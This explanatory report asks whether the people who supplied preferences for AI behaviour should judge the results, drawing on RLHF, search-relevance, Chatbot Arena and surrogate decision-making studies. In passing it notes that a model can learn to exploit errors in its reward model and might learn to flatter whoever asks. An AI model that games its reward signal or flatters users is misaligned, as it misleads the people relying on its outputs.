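# Should the People Who Supplied Preferences Also Judge Whether Outputs Honour Them?

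## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build AI models sometimes ask members of the public how those models should behave, and then try to act on the answers. Somebody must decide whether the result does what people asked for. The people who answered are the obvious judges, but a researcher can also recruit people who weren't consulted or give the job to an AI model, and the verdict may depend on that choice.

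In a hypothetical case, a company recruits 500 adults at random from one country and asks them how its chatbot should answer political questions. Ruth, a retired nurse, writes that it should give both sides equal room and not offer an opinion. About two thirds of the 500 want roughly the same, and the rest want a straight answer. The company adjusts the model to follow the majority. Six months later, the company wants to know whether the model complies and has to choose whom to ask.

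OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a case close to this one. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked candidate answers to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

### From the question to the verdict

Several steps lie between Ruth's sentence and the chatbot's answer, and each can lose something.

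The first step is elicitation, in which researchers choose what to ask and therefore what record they will have to work from. OpenAI's participants ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had 1,002 Americans write rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's rules through Polis, an online platform for short statements. Ruth could type her wish about equal room directly into Polis, but somebody would have to infer it if she only ranked answers.

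Aggregation turns the many records into one target. The Polis participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The researchers sorted the voters into two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in the list of principles that the AI company Anthropic already used. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A rule supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72 and just miss the list, while one supported by 95% and 50% would score 0.475. The researchers then merged near-duplicates and reworded the remaining statements as instructions. For example, a statement that AI should be respectful became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. Ruth's rule might therefore appear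 in someone else's words or be left out.

The next step is to produce the output. In the running example this means training a model, though in other projects the output is a budget or a short list of opinions.

Judgement is the last step, and both the choice of judge and what the judge sees matter. If Ruth reads one of the chatbot's answers and says it is not what she asked for, no one can tell from her verdict alone whether her view lost the vote, was distorted in the rewording, or was not learned in training. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, went back to the people who had supplied the preferences, 500 Americans whom a chatbot had interviewed about their values, and 89.1% of them felt well represented. But they were judging the process and the resulting map of values, because the researchers left the training of a model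 to later work. Huang and colleagues trained a model and asked raters, recruited separately, to compare it with another one. The raters judged which model was more helpful and which was less harmful, not whether it followed the public's rules. Huang and colleagues define success as behaviour consistent with what a public wants, and they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of it. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants either, and concedes that establishing the ground truth would require asking them.

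### How human feedback trains a model

Most AI experiments on this subject use a family of training methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the classic method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and used the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer by giving each answer a single score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.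 Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually also penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point, because the score is only a proxy for what people want and the model can learn to exploit errors in the score.

This is now one of several stages of training, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and AI models often supply the comparisons in place of people. In Huang and colleagues' work, an AI model compared pairs of answers against the public's principles, and those comparisons steered the training. Whoever supplies the comparisons, the reward model is a poor judge of the finished product, because training has already pushed the answers towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

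The recipe also assumes that people have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this holds well enough when one answer is clearly better than another, but much less well for value-laden judgements. They give political neutrality as a case where people may make up a view on the spot. If Ruth did that, she never had much of a preference for the company to honour.

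### Three things "honouring" can mean

Fidelity is how closely an output matches what the preference-giver said at the time. When people state their wishes in numbers, a researcher can calculate it. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, built AI agents that speak for individuals in a policy discussion, and tested them first on simulated people who each divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. Their measure of similarity is 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the person's budget and the group's. If someone wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group gave each priority 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80. Ruth's wish for "equal room" can't be calculated this way, so somebody has to read the answer and decide how well it matches what she said.

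Fidelity must also be measured against a specific record, either each person's own statement or the rule that won. An answer that gives no opinion is faithful to the rule the company adopted and to Ruth's statement, but not to the statements of the third of the 500 people who wanted a straight answer. A study's report of fidelity is therefore incomplete unless it names the record used.

Present satisfaction is how well an output suits what the preference-giver wants at the time of judging it. Anthis and colleagues asked about this when they moved from simulated people to 746 real ones. On a ten-point scale, participants rated the process in which an agent spoke for them 6.9 on average, and the one in which they spoke for themselves 7.6. These ratings can't be converted into similarity scores, partly because the participants' own budgets had changed during the study.

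The remaining sense of "honouring" is acceptability to the population that the preference-givers represent. The company consulted 500 people because it could not consult everyone, and it hopes that the whole country will find the chatbot acceptable. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define this idea precisely for political answers in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They split people by their position on an issue and average each side's approval of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. Of the answers left, the neutral one is the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. An answer that scores 0.50 with both sides is perfectly balanced, but it loses to one that scores 0.70 and 0.68 because both sides prefer the second answer.

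An output can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose Ruth's landlord has raised her rent in the six months since the survey, and she now asks the chatbot whether the city should cap rents. It replies with a paragraph for each side and no conclusion, exactly as she requested. Supporters and opponents of a cap might both accept this reply, but Ruth now finds it evasive. A reply favouring a cap would please her, but it would break the rule she proposed and annoy most opponents of a cap. The tests could also give different results if the 500, despite the random draw, included too many people who enjoy reading about politics. Two careful paragraphs could then satisfy nearly all of them and bore the rest of the country.

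How much satisfaction and acceptability conflict in practice has to be measured. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues, some balanced and some written from one side. Balanced answers lost less than 10% in approval, on average, compared with answers that took the reader's own side. The conflict looks mild for political answers of this kind.

### The judges and what they can observe

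A preference-giver is a person whose stated choices, opinions or principles went into the output being judged. Ruth and the other 499 are all preference-givers. A fresh evaluator is a judge who contributed no preferences to that output. Fresh evaluators do one of two different jobs.

A stand-in judges on behalf of a particular preference-giver. The company might hand a stranger Ruth's sentence and ask whether she would accept the reply about rents. An AI model can do this too. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, had a language model read what a person had written about abortion policy and predict how far that person would agree with a new statement. OpenAI used a model in a similar role, to check whether participants' written reasons supported a proposed change to its rules. (The company's better-known automatic judge, the Model Spec Ranker, does something else.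 It ranks answers according to the Spec, so the roughly 80% agreement that OpenAI reports between it and the participants measures how well the existing rulebook suited them.)

A peer evaluator comes from the same population as the preference-givers and judges by his or her own preferences. Fish and colleagues used peers for their final test. After condensing the opinions of 100 Americans into five statements, they asked a new sample of 100 how well the statements captured their views. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on the contractors whose rankings had trained the model, but they also checked their results with contractors who had produced no training data.

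Research on labelling has its own terms for part of this. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares how writers and outsiders label the emotions in the same posts. It calls the writers' labels "first-party" and the outsiders, human or AI, "third-party" annotators. These third-party annotators are stand-ins. The terms don't cover peers, who don't try to infer what anyone else thinks or feels.

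Each judge can directly observe something different. Only Ruth can observe her own present satisfaction. She is less able to judge fidelity than she may think, because unless the researcher shows her the old survey form, she is comparing the reply with her memory of what she wrote. She does know what she meant, including whether "equal room" was about word counts or about treating both sides with respect. A stand-in who holds the form can compare the reply with its words, and so judge fidelity to the text, but can only guess at what Ruth meant and how satisfied she is now. A peer can report only his or her own reaction, but the reactions of enough randomly chosen peers measure acceptability directly. The 500 are also a random sample and could supply an estimate of acceptability, except that they have by now spent some time thinking about chatbots and politics and the rest of the country has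 not.

Even when a question is carefully worded, people may answer it by reporting how much they like the output. Stray and colleagues asked raters separately whether they approved of an answer, whether it was fair, whether it was biased, whether it summarised the issue well and whether it included their own view. The ratings correlated so strongly that the researchers treat them as one underlying attitude. None of the questions concerned an earlier statement by the rater, so the finding does not settle whether the same is true of fidelity. Still, if a company asks Ruth whether the chatbot followed her instructions, her answer may reflect whether she liked the reply.

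The choice of judge also matters during training. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also pick the better answer, and credits the idea to the AI researcher John Schulman. Separating the two jobs might keep models from learning to flatter whoever is asking. But it would make long conversations impractical to collect, because they have to continue in real time and the writer would be waiting for someone else's choice.

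### The case for each judge

The case for asking Ruth is that the preference is hers and only she knows what she meant. A company that says it has honoured her wishes without checking with her is relying only on its own judgement.

The case for a fresh evaluator is that Ruth is not a neutral judge. She may say yes because people tend to say yes (acquiescence, which also affects fresh evaluators), she may think better of a chatbot she helped shape (an ownership effect), or she may have changed her mind since the survey. A stand-in can judge the chatbot against what she wrote, and peers can answer on behalf of the millions of people who will use it but were not among the 500.

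## How much better people judge results for their own requests

People usually leave much of what they want out of a request. When Ruth asks the chatbot whether the city should cap rents, she knows that her own rent has just gone up, which proposal the council is debating, and whether she wants to make up her mind or win an argument with her brother. Her question includes none of this, so a stranger who judges the reply has to guess.

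Researchers who study search engines have argued for decades about who should judge search results, so they have tested how much it matters whether the judge made the request. *The Effectiveness of Non-User Relevance Assessments* (1967) describes services in which subject experts screened documents for the person who had requested them. Many writers at the time held that only that person could judge which documents were relevant.

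### What strangers have to guess

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) asked eight academics to grade passages of text as answers to 43 real search queries, and to write down what they thought each searcher wanted. One query was about the types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, that result from cerebral palsy. One academic imagined a patient's sibling wondering how the illness would develop. Another imagined a reader with medical training who already knew the definitions, and so rejected nearly every passage. Agreement on this query was 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both readings are sensible, but the person who typed the query could have said which was right.

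People judging someone else's request may also stop trying to guess what it means. *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (Kinney, Huffman and Zhai, 2008) compared general evaluators with experts on specialist queries. The general evaluators disagreed more about what the queries meant, and often seemed to give up and look for matching keywords. Keyword matching consistently favours the search engine that returns pages full of the query's own words, whereas wrong guesses about meaning may favour different engines on different queries.

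### Google's test of owners and strangers

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, measured the advantage of judging one's own request. They could not trace the people behind the queries in Google's logs, so they collected queries from people they could identify. On seven occasions over 19 weeks, they invited a large pool of paid assessors in the United States to pick one query from their own Google search history. The query had to come from a private search, outside their paid work. This produced 23,530 queries, each with a known "owner".

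The researchers then ran six experiments. In each one, assessors saw a query above two side-by-side sets of ten results. They chose the set they would prefer as the person who had typed the query, or "no preference". Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors picked at random. Nothing on the screen showed whose query it was, so owners could recognise theirs only from memory. In this report's terms, the owners were preference-givers and the others were stand-ins who knew only the query.

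To tell who judged better, the researchers needed to know in advance which set of results was better. They assumed that Google's ranking is better, on average, than any rearrangement of it. In five of the experiments, they made the worse sets by spoiling that ranking in different ways. The last two columns below give the smallest number of assessors needed to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the better set was better.

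| Experiment | Better set | Worse set | Owners needed | Non-owners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | Its 1st result, then its 42nd to 50th | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | Google's top ten | The top ten, with two results from places 2–5 and two from places 6–10 trading places | 191 | 322 |
| 3 | Google's top ten | The top eight, with the 11th and 12th results inserted after the first | 60 | 60 |
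| 4 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | The same, with the 21st result inserted in fifth place and the 20th dropped | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| 5 | Google's top ten | The top ten for the same query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

In all five experiments, owners preferred the better set more strongly than non-owners did. The difference was statistically significant in Experiments 1, 2 and 5, but in Experiments 3 and 4 it could easily have been due to chance.

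Experiment 5, where knowing the searcher's purpose should help most, gave the largest saving, 44%. One of its queries, "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", lost the word "Mastercard". A stranger may find either set of results good, but the owner knows whether the missing word mattered. Owners in this experiment chose the worse set less often than non-owners did. In Experiment 1, owners chose it about as often as non-owners but had no preference less often.

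Owners may also have had an advantage because they had already searched Google for these queries and might prefer a list that looked familiar. The researchers designed Experiment 1 to rule this out. Its two sets shared Google's first result, and the other nine results in each came from beyond the first page. Owners still did better, so familiarity can't explain their whole advantage. But their saving was 21%, about half of what it was in Experiments 2 and 5, where the better set was Google's actual first page, so familiarity may explain part of the larger savings. However, owners saved nothing in Experiment 3, which also used the actual first page.

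### Why a small advantage can save many judges

Chouldechova and Mease scored each verdict +1 for the better set, 0 for no preference and −1 for the worse set. The owners' average score was only 0.003 to 0.049 higher than the non-owners'. How much this small difference matters depends on how hard the two sets are to tell apart.

An average score from n assessors has a margin of error of about 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual scores. The average score m must be larger than this margin to show that one set is better, which requires n > (1.96 × s)²/m². For the same s, a study with half the average score therefore needs four times as many assessors.

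Suppose that s is 0.8 and that owners average 0.04 more than non-owners. If the difference between the sets is subtle and non-owners average 0.05, a study needs 984 non-owners or 304 owners, so using owners reduces the sample by 680 people. If the difference is obvious and non-owners average 0.35, the study needs 21 non-owners or 17 owners, so the same advantage reduces the sample by only four.

The formula gives the value of an advantage but doesn't show whether owners have one. Experiment 4 had the subtlest change of the five, a single inserted result, so a real advantage would have most reduced the number of people needed there. Using owners reduced it by only 11%. Perhaps even someone who knows exactly what they were looking for can't see much difference between Google's 15th result and its 21st.

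If an owner's verdict costs twice as much as a stranger's, strangers would have been cheaper in Experiment 5, because 43 strangers would have been enough and the 24 owners cost as much as 48.

### When more strangers would not have helped

Experiment 6 tested a real change that Google was considering, using the 4,420 queries that the change affected. Nobody knew beforehand which set of results was better. Earlier assessors had rated the change fairly negatively, but measurements of ordinary users' behaviour were much closer to neutral, and Google did not know which to believe. In the new experiment, non-owners again rated the change negatively, while owners were close to neutral, like the ordinary users. The gap between the groups was significant.

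In the first five experiments, Google could have made up for the strangers' weaker judgement by hiring more of them. In the sixth, hiring more would only have made the company more confident in a verdict that owners didn't share. The sixth experiment is only one case, and Chouldechova and Mease did not reveal what the change was or publish the data on users' behaviour. They admit that they can't make this argument convincing without that information.

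The researchers could use only 39% to 55% of the queries in each experiment, because each query needed a verdict from its owner and at least one other assessor, and many people did not respond. Drop-out also affects whom the remaining judges represent. In a longer study, more owners would leave and could no longer judge their own queries. The queries were also unusual in having about half the rate of spelling errors found in Google's American logs, possibly because people picked the corrected version of a search from their history.

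Two features of the design may have made the owners' advantage look smaller than it is in ordinary use. The researchers encouraged people to leave out highly personal searches, which are probably the ones a stranger understands least. They also showed everyone the same results, whereas search engines increasingly adapt results to a user's location and history. Chouldechova and Mease expect a larger gap for personalised results, perhaps so large that non-owners would be useless in many experiments. A chatbot that remembers its user's earlier conversations raises the same problem, since a stranger who hasn't read them can't tell whether the chatbot used them well.

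### Different judges, similar rankings

Older research seems to show that the choice of judge hardly matters. Lesk and Salton (1968), in *Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation*, tested whether a comparison of search methods changes when someone other than the query's writer judges the documents. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, describes the design. Eight people wrote 48 queries and judged which of 1,268 abstracts were relevant to their own queries. Each then judged the abstracts for six queries that someone else had written.

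The documents judged relevant by the people who wrote the queries and by the second judges overlapped by only 30%. Overlap is the number of documents that both judges call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. For example, if each judge picks 13 documents and six are the same, they have picked 20 different documents between them, and the overlap is 6/20, or 30%. Despite the low overlap, Lesk and Salton found that the three search methods came out in the same order whichever judgements they used.

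*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) repeated the test on a larger scale with material from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In TREC, the person who writes a topic normally judges the documents too. Two more assessors judged a sample of documents for each of 49 topics, and the overlap among all three judges was again 30%. In a second test, assessors at another institution judged more than 13,000 documents for 50 topics, with an overlap of 33%. Voorhees ranked 33 search systems in the first test and 74 in the second, and the order stayed much the same whichever judgements were used. Parry and colleagues put the rank correlation at 0.89, so about 19 out of 20 pairs of systems kept their order.

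Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, got less reassuring results when they compared three groups of judges. "Gold" judges had written the topics and were experts in the task, "silver" judges were experts but had not written the topics, and "bronze" judges were neither experts nor topic writers. Agreement between the groups was low, and the search systems' scores and rankings shifted slightly but consistently. Gold judges agreed more with silver judges than with bronze ones, so when the person who wrote a request isn't available, an expert seems to be a better substitute than a non-expert.

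Saracevic reviewed seven studies of this kind and found several exceptions to the general finding that rankings are stable. Performance on individual queries often changed noticeably with the judge. In one study, two search techniques that performed almost equally well did not keep their order. Rankings also changed when researchers counted only highly relevant documents. Saracevic thinks that averaging over many queries explains at least part of the stability.

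The repeat by Parry and colleagues suggests that this still holds for modern systems. They took a popular test collection from 2019, brought in two new judges for each query, and got a rank correlation of 0.90. But some pairs of systems swapped places often, especially when one used a large language model and the other an older kind of neural network. The queries came from the logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, so neither the old judges nor the new ones had written them. The study therefore tests the effect of replacing one outside judge with another, and it can't show how the searchers themselves would have judged the results.

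### Whether the findings conflict

The studies conflict much less than they seem to. Suppose that strangers misunderstand half of all requests and choose at random on those. If owners would give the better system an average score of 0.10, strangers will give it 0.05. The better system still wins, but showing this takes about four times as many judges. Lesk and Salton, like Voorhees, asked whether the ranking survives. Chouldechova and Mease asked how well each group could tell the better set from the worse one. Their strangers also got the order right in all five experiments where there was a right answer.

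The strangers in Voorhees's study also had more information about each request than Google's assessors, who had only the query. According to Parry and colleagues, each TREC topic had a title of about three words, a description of about 20 words, and an explanation of about 65 words of what would count as relevant. The topics may also have been easier for strangers to judge because the people who wrote them were writing for a test and may have had no private need for the answer.

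Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, tested written context using people's real searches. Twenty people, mostly staff and students at a British university, each described two searches they had recently done or were about to do. Their descriptions averaged 86 words and explained why they wanted the information and what a relevant page would contain. Each person then judged web pages for their own searches and for four belonging to other people.

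For the 16 searches that both the owner and five strangers judged, strangers agreed with the owner on 79% of the verdicts. Agreement was 84% for questions with a single answer, such as when the original Vienna State Opera House was completed, and 75% for open ones, such as what caused the recession that began in 2008. The overlap was 61%, about twice what Lesk and Salton found. Strangers were slower and less confident and knew much less about the subject, but those who knew more did not agree with the owner more often. A paragraph of explanation seems able to replace much of what the owner knows, though the study was small and had no group of strangers who saw only the query.

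The majority verdict of the five strangers would have matched the owner in 79% of cases, the same as a single stranger's. If the disagreements had been careless slips by individuals, taking a majority should have removed many of them. The owners may instead have left something out of their descriptions that all the strangers missed in the same way, or they may have been inconsistent themselves. Saracevic cites a 1964 study in which 46 professionals judged which technical documents were relevant to their own interests, then judged them again a month later. When they read the full documents, their two sets of judgements agreed only 54% of the time.

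Owners may also be answering a different question. One participant in Wakeling and colleagues' study wondered whether to judge results by what they knew the search was really for or by the written description, which is the choice between present satisfaction and fidelity. Others had already read about their subject and considered whether a page told them anything new, which a stranger could not do.

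Averaging does not remove errors that all lean the same way. If strangers tend to match keywords, they will favour a search engine that does the same, however many of them a company hires. Something similar may have happened in Experiment 6, but nobody outside Google can check without the details. Strangers can probably judge correctly whether a new version of the company's chatbot is clearly better than the old one, but an average over 500 other people's questions cannot show whether the reply about rents suited Ruth.

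### Prompt authors as judges of chatbots

Chatbot developers often ask the person who wrote a prompt to judge the answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. To check the quality of these votes, Chiang and colleagues (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024) took 160 votes on GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model, and 160 on GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, whom the researchers call experts, then judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

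The prompt authors agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the expert and the pair of models. The two experts agreed with each other 90% of the time on the first pair and 79% on the second. GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with the prompt authors about as often as the experts did. Everyone preferred GPT-4-Turbo overall, but the prompt authors gave it a smaller lead. It beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of the prompt authors' votes, compared with 87% and 89% of the two experts' votes. It beat GPT-3.5-Turbo in 76% of the prompt authors' votes, compared with 83% and 89% of the experts'.

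In Google's experiments, people judging their own requests favoured the better set more strongly than outsiders did, but on Arena they favoured the stronger model less strongly. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between people who judged their own requests and experts to mistakes by the former, including overlooking factual errors. This is plausible, because people often ask about things they don't know. Someone who asks when a treaty came into force can tell whether the reply is about the right treaty, but may not know whether the date is correct.

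The explanation assumes that the experts were right when they disagreed with the authors. Google's researchers had an independent reason to think one set of results was better, but on Arena there was only one person's opinion against another's. An expert may have preferred a thorough answer when the author wanted a quick one. The experts also checked facts, which gave them an advantage. Showing the authors the results of those checks and letting them vote again would have been informative, because any remaining disagreement could then reflect what the authors knew about their own requests.

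Carelessness may also explain the authors' weaker preference. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) assume that users are the best judges of answers to their own prompts but have no particular reason to vote carefully. Their method shows a user answers from two models, one known to be stronger, and estimates the user's attentiveness from how often they pick the stronger one. They model the chance of this as 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2), where μ is how often a fully attentive person would pick the stronger model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.7, a user with an η of 0.2 picks the stronger model 54% of the time.

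The arithmetic is the same as in the search experiments. An η of 0.5 halves the stronger model's lead in a user's votes, so a study of such users needs about four times as many votes. Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness from past votes and drop the users who score low. Models trained on the remaining votes did better.

Carelessness is hard to tell from unusual needs. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, with prompts on which that model is only slightly better, or mostly careless, with prompts on which it always wins. Votes alone aren't enough to tell which, so in their main analysis Cai and Li assume that μ is the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons judged by engineers or language experts. The method then uses these outsiders' opinions to decide which users are paying attention. If the weaker model suits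 somebody better, perhaps because its answers are shorter, the method will treat that person as careless and may discard some of the private knowledge that was the reason for asking users.

People judging answers to their own requests are also more reliable when they compare two answers than when they decide whether an answer is good enough. Arena lets them vote that both answers are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on models that did not change over that period. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among voters the researchers could track over time. Yet in 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner did not change. If the company asks Ruth every year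 whether the chatbot's replies are good enough, a falling score may only mean that she has been using better chatbots.

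## How well a stand-in can judge for someone else

Strangers seem to judge search results better once they have read a paragraph about what the searcher wanted. A stranger who has read Ruth's survey form might also be able to judge the reply about rents on her behalf, and so might her brother, who has known her all his life.

Either of them might lack information, such as what Ruth meant by "equal room". The brother might also project his own preferences onto her. If he likes straight answers, he may find the reply evasive and expect her to feel the same. The stranger might fall back on what most people in the survey wanted, which works only for people with typical preferences.

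With a careful study, researchers can separate three kinds of error that an overall score combines. Errors that come from ignorance should become less common when the stand-in has more information. Projection produces errors that lean towards the stand-in's own view when the stand-in and the other person disagree. Reliance on the group produces errors about people who disagree with the majority.

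### Relatives who predict medical choices

Doctors have long needed stand-ins, because patients in a coma or with advanced dementia can't say which treatments they want. In the United States, doctors usually turn to a "surrogate", either someone the patient chose or the next of kin. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called "substituted judgement".

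An unconscious patient can't say whether a surrogate judged their wishes correctly, so researchers use hypothetical cases while the patient can still answer. In one case, the patient imagines having been in a coma for months after a stroke, with little chance of waking. The patient says whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer.

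*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) combined 16 studies in which surrogates predicted patients' choices. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, and those the patient had chosen did no better than the next of kin.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Spalding (2021), in *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making*, examined 25 studies and found that agreement was generally poor, though the quality of the methods varied. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reported a median accuracy of 71%, with about half of the studies between 64% and 75%.

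### What relatives know beyond the average

Whether 68% is good depends on how well someone who had never met the patient could do. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested this with a rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuse it. On sufficiently detailed scenarios from earlier studies, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

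Despite the tie, relatives may still know something special about the patient, because they and the rule could be right about different people. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* studied 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. In its first scenario, patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates predicted 96% of the choices correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a rule that always predicted "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who refused the drug.

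The researchers corrected for chance agreement using kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Patients and surrogates each said "yes" 97.5% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, they would still agree in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1%, of cases. The observed agreement was 96.0%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. It was lower in the other scenarios and fell to −0.02 in one about joining a clinical trial.

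Knowing someone for decades does not guarantee better results. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared what 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over believed about their partner's wishes with what the partner said. When asked whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment after losing the capacity to decide, with little hope of regaining it, 81% were right, 8% were wrong and the rest said they had no idea. Yet about 95% of the sample wanted to forgo the treatment, so assuming that everybody did would have been more accurate than relying on the partners' answers.

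Partners did worse on some of the less medical questions. For example, 42% misjudged whether choosing where to die was important to their partner at all. Even so, more than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. People who said "very well" got only 0.66 more of the 11 general preferences exactly right than people who said they knew them poorly, so the company would learn little from the brother's confidence.

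### Whether talking about it helps

If surrogates lack only information, discussing treatment preferences with the patient should help them predict those preferences, but the evidence that it does is mixed. The 2006 review found that surrogates who had done so predicted no better than those who hadn't. Clayton and colleagues, however, found five studies in which planning or discussion was associated with better predictions. In one of them, with 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had spoken to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. For a surrogate who would otherwise be right 60% of the time, that would mean being right 74% of the time.

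Some of this difference may have existed before the conversation, since people who can talk about death together may already understand each other better. Clayton and colleagues also list two analyses of 2,750 pairs each. In one, surrogates were less often unsure when patients had discussed their wishes, but made no fewer errors. In the other, surrogates who had talked informally about end-of-life care did not predict more accurately.

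A general conversation may also not show how strongly someone feels. In another study, surrogates mostly knew which values mattered to the patient but underrated how important 16 of the 24 values were. Ruth's brother may know that she likes balance without knowing whether she would give up a useful answer to get it.

Stand-ins need to understand both the person and the situation. In a trial with 14 pairs, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia correctly predicted the wishes of the person they represented, compared with a third of those who only heard the illness described. The video contained nothing about those wishes, but it may have made the question clearer. The size of the improvement means little because the trial was so small and offered so few treatment options.

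### Projection and caution

Meier and colleagues summarise earlier research as finding that surrogates often project their own preferences onto the patient. A surrogate who does this can still make many correct predictions. Suppose Ruth and her brother would give the same verdict on 70 of 100 chatbot replies. If he reports only his own reaction, he'll be right about those 70 and wrong about the other 30. If he has real but imperfect knowledge of her, he might also get 70 right, but these could include 49 replies on which they agree and 21 on which they differ. A researcher can distinguish these cases only by recording the brother's own opinion of each reply as well as his prediction of hers.

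Projection also leads to fewer errors when relatives do it than when strangers do, to the extent that families share a background and opinions. A stranger who projected his own views onto Ruth would judge well for her only if he happened to agree with her.

Surrogates may also predict a preference correctly but not follow it. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) describes research in which people predicted that others would take risks similar to their own, but took fewer risks when choosing for them. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, the same researchers found that surrogates believed in following their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own.

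Clear instructions may reduce this problem. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which relatives were more accurate when researchers specifically told them to decide as the patient would. The company should therefore ask a stand-in "Would Ruth accept this reply?" rather than "Is this a good reply for Ruth?", which invites the stand-in to decide what is good for her.

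### Predicting patients with statistics and language models

If a crude rule can match relatives, a better one might beat them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the best-known proposal for such a rule, the Patient Preference Predictor, to the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about their treatment preferences and characteristics such as age, religion and occupation. A statistical model could then use a patient's characteristics to estimate what they would probably want.

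Critics object that such a prediction uses the wrong kind of evidence, however accurate it is on average. If 90% of people like the patient refuse a treatment, following the statistic will usually give the right result. But a patient in the other 10% would be denied a treatment they wanted because of other people's choices rather than their own values.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tried to answer this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing to train a language model further on material specific to the patient, so that it could infer what that individual would want. Marchegiani (2026) replies in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient wrote about ventilators in his emails, a relative can read them, and otherwise the model has to guess from messages about other things. This argument is less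 convincing when the evidence consists of small hints across thousands of messages, which no relative has time to read. But the proposal's supporters have not yet built and formally tested a complete version, so nobody knows whether a model can use such hints.

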